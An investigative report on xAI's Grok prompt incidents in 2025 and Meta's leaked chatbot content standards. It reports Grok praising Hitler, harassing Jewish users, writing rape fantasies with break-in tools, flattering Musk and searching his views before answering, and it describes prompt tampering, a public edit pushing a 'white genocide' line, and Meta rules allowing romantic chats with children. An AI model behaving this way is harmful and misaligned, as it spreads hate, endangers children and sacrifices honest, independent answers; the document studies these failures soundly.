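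Musk's conduct afterward is weak evidence of whether he was involved. He kept posting about discrimination against white South Africans, and on Thursday he complained that the country would not license his Starlink satellite service because he is not Black. Platformer reported that he had not commented on the Grok episode when it published its article. In February, Babuschkin had said outright that Musk was not involved, but the May statement does not mention Musk. A company can have many reasons to leave out a denial, though the omission is odd when it had readily offered one three months earlier.

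The remaining explanation is that one employee acted alone. VentureBeat suggested a political stunt, a disgruntled worker making a statement, or an experiment gone wrong. There is no evidence of sabotage. An employee trying to embarrass Musk would explain why the replies were so ridiculous, but a bad prompt can also produce such replies by accident.

Most likely, someone at xAI wanted Grok to stop contradicting Musk about South Africa and wrote the instruction in a hurry. It is unknown whether that person acted on an order, a hint or a guess. xAI says the change was unauthorized but has published nothing that would let an outsider check.

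### The Holocaust reply

On Thursday, May 15, the day after the edit, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok answered about 6 million and attributed the figure to historical records cited by "mainstream sources". It then wrote that it was skeptical of such figures because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". In the same reply, it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. The US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as a form of Holocaust denial.

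The next day, Grok posted that the reply was "not intentional denial" but the result of a "programming error" on May 14. Several outlets, including NZCity and DeepLearning.AI, attributed this explanation to xAI, but the copy of TechCrunch's report in aggregoctt's *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’* (2025) shows that the quoted words came from Grok's post. The Decoder noted on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the reply was related to the edit. In another answer, Grok defended what it had written as "nuanced, not skeptical".

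The edit could have caused Grok's replies about the Holocaust. If the text that Tufekci obtained is roughly right, the edit instructed Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggests that the model may have applied this to the Holocaust too. However, the South Africa replies had died down by Thursday, so xAI had probably already removed the instruction.

A second possible cause is an instruction that nobody had disowned, in the prompt that xAI published on Thursday: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The New York Times connected this line to another odd reply from those days, in which Grok warned a user that mainstream sources might be distorting the career of the actor Timothée Chalamet. The same instruction may well have led Grok to question historians' figures for a death toll.

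By Sunday, Grok was giving the 6 million figure and citing extensive historical evidence, but NZCity reported that the line about skepticism was still in force about a week later. The line therefore did not make the Holocaust reply inevitable, though it may have made such a reply more likely. xAI may also have changed something else in the meantime. If the line contributed, the new review process would not have helped, because the company had evidently approved the line.

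### The first published prompts

The repository xAI opened on GitHub is called grok-prompts. According to Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese developer's guide to the release, the repository started with instructions for the chat assistant, a research tool called DeepSearch, a feature that explains posts on X, and the @grok bot. Much of the text is mundane. For instance, the chat assistant's prompt lists what the assistant can do with uploaded files, and includes a passage about memory only when that function is on.

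The bot's prompt included instructions to be extremely skeptical, to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", and to treat the results placed above as a first-pass internet search that "are NOT your beliefs". So the bot did receive a body of text along with each question, much as Fraser had supposed, but that doesn't prove that anyone hid the South Africa instruction there.

The repository could not settle the matter because its version history does not include the edit that led xAI to create the repository. xAI had already restored the earlier prompt by the time it opened the repository.

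The public could also propose changes through pull requests, in which an outsider submits an edit and someone at xAI accepts or rejects it. A user called ExistentialEnso proposed that Grok always regard claims of white genocide in South Africa as true and cite "Kill the Boer". Other users cheered the proposal, and an xAI engineer accepted it. NZCity reports that xAI reversed the change before it took effect on X.

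ExistentialEnso argued that if a stranger could get such a line accepted, a rogue employee could do it more easily. That somewhat overstates the danger, because xAI kept the public copy of the prompt separate from the live bot. But the engineer who accepted the proposal was doing the kind of review that xAI had just promised would protect the prompt.

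## July 2025: unpublished instructions and sixteen hours of antisemitic replies

In July 2025, less than two months after xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, @grok spent much of a day praising Adolf Hitler and abusing people with Jewish surnames. xAI blamed old instructions that a code update had reactivated. At least one of those instructions had never appeared in the public repository.

### Musk's announcement and the published lines

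In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had recently been more common than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a version that would rewrite all human knowledge. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

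On Friday, July 4, Musk posted that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He didn't say what the company had changed. Grok's published prompt changed at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, July 6, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. For questions about current events, Grok now had to look for sources representing all parties and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It was also to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated, and never to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly.

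Nobody at xAI called these edits unauthorized or accidental. They match what Musk had asked for in public, so they count as owner-directed. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that it was unclear whether he was driving them. The May prompt had told Grok not to defer blindly to the media. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new wording was more aggressive. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by July 11 the Times had measured a shift to the right in Grok's answers.

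Some of the trouble began before those lines appeared on GitHub. Over the weekend, a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok answered yes and pointed to Jewish executives. Gizmodo was already reporting strange replies on Sunday, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. Grok also blamed budget cuts by Trump and Musk for deaths in the Texas floods that weekend, adding "Facts over feelings", so xAI's changes had not stopped it from criticizing Musk.

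xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the live bot may have received the new lines before Sunday evening. Either way, the Hollywood reply came before the update that xAI later blamed.

### From the update to the shutdown

That update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7 (2 a.m. Tuesday in New York). It changed upstream code, and nobody outside the company could detect the change.

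On Tuesday, Grok got into an argument about an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, which had called the children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". It began calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. It also wrote rape fantasies about a real X user and listed tools for breaking into his home. Members of Congress quoted those replies in a letter to Musk, which Josh Gottheimer's office published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025). According to a later congressional letter, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

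Users provoked much of this. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust, NPR reported, and the question about the historical figure came in the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, who founded the far-right social network Gab. On July 9 Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. CBS News reported that when users told Grok it had misidentified the woman in a picture as Steinberg, it admitted the mistake but kept making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation, which eagerness to please doesn't explain very well.

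xAI says it disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the update. This roughly fits what people saw from outside. NPR reported that the bot stopped giving text answers on Tuesday afternoon and for a while produced only images.

xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. Press reports put the deletion on Tuesday, July 8, while Neumann and colleagues date the commit July 9. Time zones probably account for the difference, because from 5 p.m. in California it was already July 9 in the universal time that many computer records use.

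### The explanation of July 12

xAI posted an apology and a technical account on the @grok page during the night of July 11 to 12. *groks instructies*, a Dutch-language web page, has the fullest copy. According to xAI, the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and had nothing to do with the language model itself. The update had activated deprecated code. Programmers call code deprecated when they have marked it as outdated and mean to stop using it but have not yet removed it.

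The revived code added 11 instructions to the text the model received but left the system prompt unchanged. Most are mundane, such as replying in the language of the post, leaving out links, and not promising to do things for users. One is almost identical to the line on skepticism in the prompt that xAI had published in May. Another tells Grok that it is "maximally based", which is internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology.

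xAI singled out three of the instructions as "operative", meaning responsible for the bad replies:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not worry about offending people who are politically correct.
- It should pick up a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that" in its answer.
- It should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what was already in the post.

xAI said the instructions had three effects. Grok sometimes set aside its core values to be engaging, and so voiced "unethical or controversial opinions". It reinforced any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. It also prioritized fitting in with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing. xAI linked only the third effect to a particular line, the one about tone.

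The mechanism is plausible because a reply that matches the tone of a thread full of jokes about Jewish surnames will be another such joke. When the next user tags the bot, the code includes that reply in the thread, so the model has an even more hateful text to match. xAI evidently worried about Grok's old posts afterward. In a later Grok 4 prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, the company ordered the model to reject outright any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" that turned up in search results.

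One of the July 8 replies also supports the claim that the bot received these instructions. Grok described MechaHitler as "engineered for maximum based output", days before anyone outside xAI could have read the instruction to be "maximally based". The word "based" is common on X, so this isn't proof, but it raises the question of why xAI left that instruction out of the lines it blamed.

xAI also described its usual safeguards. Before connecting a new model to @grok, it tests the model alone and then together with the bot's tools and prompt, on imitations of the kinds of people who use X. Technical staff monitor the live bot. xAI did not say whether the July 7 update had gone through any of these tests, which matters because the update changed no model. The monitoring worked only slowly. xAI says that it observed bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and immediately began investigating,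 yet even if that means a minute before noon, the bot stayed online for more than three hours afterward.

### How a line-removal test works

xAI says it found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation is a test in which engineers remove one part of a system, run it again and see what changes. For a prompt, they collect threads that drew bad replies and feed them to the model many times over, since its output varies by chance. Then they delete one instruction and repeat the whole exercise.

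These numbers are invented:

| Added instructions in the input | Hateful replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All of them | 60 |
| All except "tell it like it is" | 15 |
| All except "reflect the tone" | 20 |
| All except "no links" | 59 |
| None | 1 |

The instruction about links makes no difference, since one reply fewer is well within chance. Deleting the line about bluntness prevents 45 hateful replies, and deleting the one about tone prevents 40. Those add up to 85, more than the original 60, because the two lines cause most of the hateful replies in combination. Assigning each line a share of the blame would therefore be meaningless.

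Deleting one instruction at a time can also make harmful instructions look harmless. If two mean nearly the same thing, deleting either one changes little because the other is still there. This may have happened with the instructions to be "maximally based" and to tell it like it is, which are close in meaning. Engineers can guard against this by deleting lines in pairs, or by starting with none and adding them back. xAI may have done so, but it published no counts and described its tests only in that one phrase.

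An ablation also holds everything else fixed. Here that included the model and presumably the published line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI did not delete until Tuesday evening. If xAI removed only the revived instructions in its tests, it learned that the bad replies depended on those instructions. Engineers would have to remove the published line as well to learn whether the replies also depended on it.

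Such a test also cannot explain why a model told to be blunt and human would praise Hitler rather than just be rude, because that depends on its training. Patrick Hall told NPR that language models first learn from unfiltered online text, and he thought the changes had made Grok more likely to reproduce the toxic parts of it.

### The text missing from GitHub

On the day xAI published its explanation, Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that the line about offending people who are politically correct "isn't present in the history of their previous published system prompts". His two later updates to the post concern whether Grok 4 Heavy was hiding its prompt and don't affect this finding. Gruber (2025) commented that publishing prompt changes had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after May, but that the company turned out not to publish all of them.

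On July 8 the line was in use again, but the repository still didn't contain it. Code added 11 instructions to the production prompt, and the published prompt was a copy of a different file. The line's earlier absence could have an innocent explanation, since xAI had no reason to publish it if it had stopped using it before the repository opened in mid-May.

Because the instructions responsible were unpublished, outsiders suspected the wrong ones. Anyone who looked for a cause on July 8 found a new line on GitHub about politically incorrect claims, and NPR and PolitiFact both connected it with the replies. xAI deleted the line that evening, which seemed to confirm the connection. But commits collected by Neumann and colleagues show that on July 12 xAI added a sentence to the @grok prompt saying that responses "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated. A similar line, quoted in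 The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, requires "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". So xAI had either concluded that the permission was harmless or wanted it enough to accept the risk.

The two lines are easy to confuse. One allowed politically incorrect claims, and the other told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The Decoder's article confuses them, saying that xAI considered the outdated instruction to be the one about not shying away from politically incorrect statements.

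The automatically updated repository that Willison proposed would have shown the change only if it contained the complete text the model received, including the text that code adds. A copy of the system prompt file alone would have looked the same on July 7 and July 8.

The gap apparently persisted. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far Grok 4 would endorse a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience. In October 2025 the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71.0, although xAI had documented no new version. Scores through xAI's developer API averaged 24.8 both times. The change was therefore limited to the website, which rules out a new model for everyone but doesn't show whether a prompt or code was the cause. In early November Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to the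 system prompts, but there was no official documentation of it.

### Letters from Congress and xAI's reply

The letter that Gottheimer's office published came from 20 House members of both parties and is dated July 11, though Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reports that they wrote it the day before. Either way, they sent it before xAI gave its explanation. They first asked exactly what xAI had changed when Musk announced an improved Grok on July 4, including any changes to the model, its training data and its moderation, and why. Grok had told users that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters". That was a guess, like its earlier accounts of its makers, but it was reasonable to ask Musk about it. The members also asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the Nazi material came from the model's training.

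A second letter, dated July 21, came from members of both parties in the House and Senate, who sent it the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). In the text that John Hickenlooper's office (2025) released, they ask whether xAI followed its normal testing process before the updates of May 14 and July 4, and whether any sign of antisemitism had turned up beforehand. They also ask what checks on prompt changes the company had put in place after promising them in May. These are good questions, but they don't cover the July 7 update, which xAI had by then identified as the cause.

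A group of Jewish House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon rather than to xAI after the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). They wanted to know whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the government version of Grok. None of the questions sent to xAI addressed his personal access as directly.

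Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, answered the House letter in August. In her reply, which Jewish Insider obtained, she blamed "an unintended update to an upstream code path" that had "inadvertently activated deprecated instructions". She called it "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the incident involved no changes to "model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning". She said xAI had deleted the instructions and added pre-release tests.

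Lim's reply largely repeats the July 12 statement. In the passages Jewish Insider quotes, she doesn't explain what Musk's July 4 improvement consisted of. Her denial concerns "this incident", so it doesn't rule out that xAI retrained the model that week for other reasons. She also said the model was designed to "stick strongly to core beliefs of neutrality", which is close to the wording of one of the 11 deprecated instructions. Tom Suozzi, a Democrat who led the House letter, said he was encouraged by such a thorough response and warned about biased AI.

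### "Unintended" and "unauthorized"

In May, xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without permission, but in July it said that an update had had an unintended effect. Neumann and colleagues confuse the two explanations when they write that xAI attributed the July replies to "unauthorized changes", which was its label for the South Africa edit in May. An unauthorized change implies that somebody broke a rule, whereas an unintended one implies only a mistake. xAI named nobody in either case.

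There are good reasons to believe xAI's July account. The company gave the hour of the update and the text of the instructions, whereas in May it had withheld the text. Old code becoming active again is a common kind of software failure. The timing also makes a deliberate act less likely, because xAI was releasing Grok 4 on July 9 and would hardly have wanted its chatbot to praise Hitler the day before. The repairs fit the diagnosis as well. Until July 15, the @grok prompt told Grok to "never parrot the crap from context", which is what engineers would write if they thought mirroring was the problem.

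xAI's explanation changed over four days. On July 8, the company posted from the Grok account that it could update the model "where training could be improved". Musk then blamed users, and on July 12 xAI wrote that the model had played no part in the replies. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought xAI had probably begun a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI's July 12 statement contradicts this, but the company did not release the code or test results that would settle the matter.

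The Hollywood reply is a bigger difficulty because Grok wrote it at least a day before the update, so the revived instructions can't have caused it. Most likely, xAI had already made Grok more willing to say such things, on purpose or as a side effect of pleasing Musk, and the accident on July 7 then made the problem much worse. The word "unintended" would then be true of the accident but leave out the earlier change. It also leaves out that somebody at xAI had once written the line about offending people, presumably meaning Grok to follow it.

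The claim that the May edit was unauthorized is harder to accept, mainly because there is less to check. Only xAI's internal records could show who had the right to approve the edit and whether they did. The South Africa replies were so absurd that it's hard to imagine a manager approving the instruction as written, which supports the claim but doesn't rule out a careless patch made on Musk's orders. Outsiders could test part of the July account. A researcher with access to the same Grok model could add the 11 instructions to a prompt, try them on hateful threads and then delete them one by one, though the result would be only approximate without xAI's surrounding code.

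The July account also shows a weakness in xAI's May promise that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. The July update changed code, and a reviewer normally reads the lines that a change adds or removes. If the update merely switched an old function back on, those lines would not have included the 11 instructions. xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed the update.

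## July to November 2025: published edits and their measured effect on Grok's answers

xAI kept editing Grok's instructions after the MechaHitler replies, and nobody at the company called these edits mistakes. It posted the new text on GitHub, so outsiders could do something they couldn't do with the South Africa instruction: give the model the old and new prompts and compare its answers.

### The answer Musk promised to fix

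In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Latin Times quotes the reply, which also recommended media literacy classes and regulation of social media and AI platforms. "Sorry for this idiotic response," Musk wrote on July 10. "Will fix in the morning." Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

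Musk hadn't said which answer he wanted. Before the change, The Daily Beast noted that he had at various times named declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the biggest threats.

This is the clearest owner-directed change of the year, since Musk made both the complaint and the promise in public. The edit that carried it out has not been identified. The best candidate is a July 11 change to the published prompt, which told Grok to act more independently and, in words The Decoder quotes, to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Grok had supported its original answer with the World Economic Forum and government assessments, so an instruction like this would have undercut that answer.

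But the quoted instruction doesn't mention birthrates. Grok may have taken the new answer from Musk's posts, which its newest version was looking up that same week. Someone could also have added an instruction about fertility that xAI never published. The difference could also be chance, since the comparison uses only one answer from before the promise and one from after it.

### The New York Times test

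The New York Times did a more thorough comparison, based on thousands of answers, in its September 2025 article *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. The reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, where outside developers write their own system prompts, and could therefore insert the prompt xAI had used on a given date and see how Grok answered under it.

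One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, the first to invite politically incorrect claims, Grok said data linked the left to more violent incidents.

By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, according to a passage of the article quoted by FlowingData, a website on data visualization. Most of those concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. (The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on these topics, which is a weaker claim.)

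These counts are weak evidence of a rightward shift. More than half of 41 answers means at least 21 moved right, and a third means about 14 moved left. If those 35 answers had each moved left or right at random, 21 or more would have gone right about one time in six. The timing of the shifts is better evidence. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the answers became steadily more conservative from May on, except that the first update after the Hitler replies moved them sharply to the left, a change xAI reversed within days.

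| Version of the prompt | Main change | What the Times found |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Starting point | Grok declined to say which side was more violent |
| July 6 | Allowed "politically incorrect" claims | Grok said the left was |
| July 8 | Permission removed | Answers swung left; Grok said there are "potentially infinite" genders |
| July 11 | More independence, less trust in the media | Answers swung right; Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two |

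Random drift is unlikely to have changed direction twice in one week in step with xAI's edits.

According to The Decoder, xAI restored the permission for politically incorrect answers on July 15, three days after the commit that Neumann and colleagues recorded, so the company may have reversed its decision more than once within days.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public bot's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. That is a fair conclusion for the answers on government and the economy, but it doesn't explain the answers that moved left, which Musk presumably didn't want. Perhaps instructions to distrust the media and think for itself make a model rely more on what it learned in training,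 which may lean left on abortion.

### What the test can and can't show

The Times changed only the prompt, so consistent differences in the same model's answers to the same questions were caused by the prompt. The scattered tests after the February edit couldn't establish that. But eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) overstates the result when it says that Grok's answers shifted depending on what frustrated Musk on X that day, because the dated prompts the Times tested don't show who asked for them.

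The test's biggest weakness is that the reporters could use only the prompts they had. Anyone who used the GitHub text to recreate July 8 would have missed the revived instructions and gotten much milder answers than users saw on X. An API request also omits the thread that @grok reads before answering, and xAI partly blamed those threads for the July failure. The test therefore measures the effect of the published text but doesn't reproduce what people saw.

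The wording of the questions can also affect the results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared test questions made by filling in the blanks of a fixed template with questions a language model wrote from scratch. The researchers tested both kinds on Grok 4.3, a later model, in 18 settings where the question was supposed to favor no side. Its answers to the templated questions were on average 0.36 points from neutral on the study's scale, against 0.05 for the others. So a survey can make a model look more partisan than it would in ordinary use. The Times asked the same 41 questions each time, so their wording can't have produced the shifts by itself, though it may have made them look larger or smaller.

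A model's answers also vary by chance. *Don't Change My View*, a study by two researchers at Columbia University, describes a way to tell a real change from this ordinary variation. The researchers ask a model the same five general questions many times under each of two system prompts. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the lists for each batch. The researchers repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two batches and recompute the gap between the averages. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap as large as the original one, they count the difference as a real change.

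In 50 comparisons based on Grok 4's real prompt, a method for detecting prompt changes caught all 37 altered prompts and raised no false alarm in the 13 cases where the prompt was the same. The method doesn't show which way the answers moved, and it assumes that the underlying model hasn't changed.

### How far a prompt can move a model

xAI's edits were short, and the quoted lines didn't tell Grok which opinions to hold. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested what happens when a prompt does. They wrote 12 political characters, each 70 to 250 words long, in four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian, socially authoritarian) and three strengths. They gave these as system prompts to seven models, including Grok 4.3, and had each model answer 70 questions by choosing one of five labels from "strongly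 disagree" to "strongly agree". With a neutral prompt for comparison and ten repetitions, this came to 63,700 answers.

The researchers scored the answers on scales from 0 to 100 and measured the distance between a model's usual position and its position in character. A model that went from 50 to 70 on the economic scale and from 50 to 65 on the social one would have moved 25 points. Grok 4.3 moved 28.75 points on average, fifth of the seven. The others ranged from 24.04 for a DeepSeek model to 33.32 for Kimi K2. All seven moved in the direction the prompt called for. When they played the harshest authoritarian character, their average score on a scale from authority to liberty fell from about 56 to about 6.

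In the study's main result, the prompt explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The researchers acknowledge that this partly reflects their design, because they made the characters as different from each other as possible. They also cite an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) that kept the character fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. All seven models in the study by Bućan and colleagues complied with the prompts, which the design did not guarantee, since any of them could have refused or left its answers unchanged.

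Forcing a model to pick a label probably exaggerates how far its answers move, since the model can't explain a mixed view. The models chose "neutral" 38% of the time when they had no character to play, but only 2% of the time when playing a revolutionary leftist. A more extreme character didn't always move the answers further. Grok 4.3's answers moved less when it played the revolutionary than when it played a milder left-wing character.

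The two tests used different questions, models and scales, so their numbers aren't comparable, but together they suggest xAI was using only a small part of its control over Grok's answers. A sentence about the media moved the answers in both directions, while a page describing a worldview would probably have moved nearly all of them the same way.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

The newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, when he asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok answered "Israel", and its reasoning log showed a search of X for posts by Musk containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", along with a note that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

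Other users saw the same behavior. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a log in which Grok wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". But one user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, found that Grok consulted Musk's views on some questions but not on most. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it checked the polls, then Musk's posts, and wrote that the Democratic candidate's proposed $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

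Willison found no instruction telling Grok to search for Musk's views. He got it to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok had no opinion of its own to give, so it searched for Musk's because the prompt identifies it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had learned in training that Musk owns xAI. He found some support for this when he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". Grok then gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments instead of the one-word answer he had asked for.

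xAI gave nearly the same explanation on July 15. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". It described a similar problem with the question "What is your surname?" Grok has no surname, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme.

xAI published its changes to the prompts. One new line, which Willison (2025) quotes in a second post, requires answers to "stem from your independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another instructs Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Neumann and colleagues also found the line about independent analysis in the @grok prompt.

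xAI's account is believable, mainly because Willison had reached the same conclusion four days earlier from evidence anyone could check. If it's right, nobody had changed a rule, and reviewing edits to the prompt would not have caught the problem. The remedy also left the cause in place. The headline of The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) is about as far as the evidence went, since xAI had told the model not to follow Musk without retraining it.

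### The praise of Musk in November

In November 2025 @grok began ranking Musk above almost anyone users named. Its posts described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and a better choice than Peyton Manning in the 1998 football draft, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Many of these posts soon disappeared.

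Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to trick it. Some users had, for example by asking whether Musk would make a better communist than Stalin. But Grok also named Musk in answer to a straightforward question about who was the single greatest person in modern history. xAI answered Engadget's list of questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

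Grok's praise of Musk began within days of the release of a new model, Grok 4.1, so training may have caused it. VentureBeat pointed out that Musk's explanation didn't address whether training had given the model a favorable view of him. However, *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that the praise seemed to be limited to Grok on X. If the other versions ran on the same model, the cause was more likely specific to @grok, such as its prompt, its upstream code or the threads it was reading. The prompts that xAI had published three days earlier didn't explain the praise. They included an instruction not to rely on Musk's beliefs, though this didn't forbid flattering him.

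More careful measurement may not reveal why Grok's answers changed, either. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and the first push for an opinion. Grok 4.3 differed both in whom it answered and in what it said. The paper concludes that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended these differences or they were a side effect of other training decisions.

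After Musk's post, Grok toned down its praise slightly. It told a user that Musk's intelligence was among the "top 10 minds in history", The Independent reported. On November 21, it stopped answering questions that compared him with other people, according to Moore's article for the British radio station LBC. A chatbot is unlikely to drop a single subject overnight by chance, so someone at xAI probably added an instruction or a filter.

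## Up to August 2025: Meta's approved standards for its chatbots

xAI's disowned instructions were at most a few lines long and came to light within days. Meta's most disputed chatbot rules were in a long internal document that several departments had approved, and they became public only when Reuters obtained a copy and reported on it in August 2025. Among other things, the document allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

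### How staff and contractors used the document

The document is called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Many outlets carried the Reuters investigation, including Global News in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The passages it quotes pair sample prompts with answers that raters, the people who judge a model's answers, should treat as acceptable or unacceptable. Some include a note explaining why.

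Meta's moderators, who judge what users post, work from similar material. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) describes training documents from January 2025 with hypothetical posts labeled "Allow" or "Remove".

The chatbot standards set a minimum for an "acceptable" answer, so a rater could dislike an answer and still have to pass it. The document cautioned that the standards didn't necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers.

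What the standards allow affects what a model learns. Suppose a rater sees two drafts of a reply to a teenager, one friendly and one flirtatious. If the standards allow flirtation, both pass, and which one scores higher depends on something else, perhaps another guideline or the rater's own taste. The rule removes the low score that would have taught the model not to flirt, even though it doesn't require flirting. If the company also rewards answers that keep people chatting, training could push the model toward the limit of what the standards allow.

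Besides checking draft answers, some of Meta's contractors read real conversations. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that Meta, whose chatbot had a billion monthly users as of May 2025, hired people through the training companies Outlier and Alignerr to review chats and fine-tune its models. Four of these contractors complained to Business Insider that users' names, phone numbers and email addresses often appeared in the chats (Smith, 2025). It is unclear whether they worked from Meta's approved standards.

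Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are some of the best descriptions of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. The standards show which responses to a particular question Meta would accept, which is more specific than the general instructions in a system prompt.

### The main rules

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
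|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | Romantic or sensual talk; remarks on a child's attractiveness | Describing sexual actions in role-play; describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race and other protected characteristics | Statements that demean people | Statements that dehumanize people |
| Facts and advice | Wrong medical information; a false story about a living person, if it carries a disclaimer | Definitive legal, medical or financial advice; encouraging users to break the law |
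| Images of celebrities | A harmless picture in place of a sexual one | Nude or topless pictures |
| Images of violence | Punches and kicks, including to children and the elderly | Death and gore |

### Where the line ran on children

The standards allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one sample prompt, a user who is still in high school addresses the bot as a lover. *Meta Thought It Was Okay For Its AI Chatbot To Tell Kids* (Zafar) reproduces the acceptable answer, a love scene that stops just before any sexual act. In another prompt, a user says they are eight years old, and the acceptable answer praises the child's body in intimate language. *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the limit on role-play, which barred the bot from describing sexual actions to a child.

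A rater applying these rules might see a chat in which a 15-year-old describes a lonely evening and asks whether the bot loves them. The rater would approve a reply in which the bot declares its love and describes holding the user close, but reject one that narrates sex. A reply that kindly explains that the bot is a computer program and suggests calling a friend would also pass, but the quoted rules give the rater no reason to prefer it.

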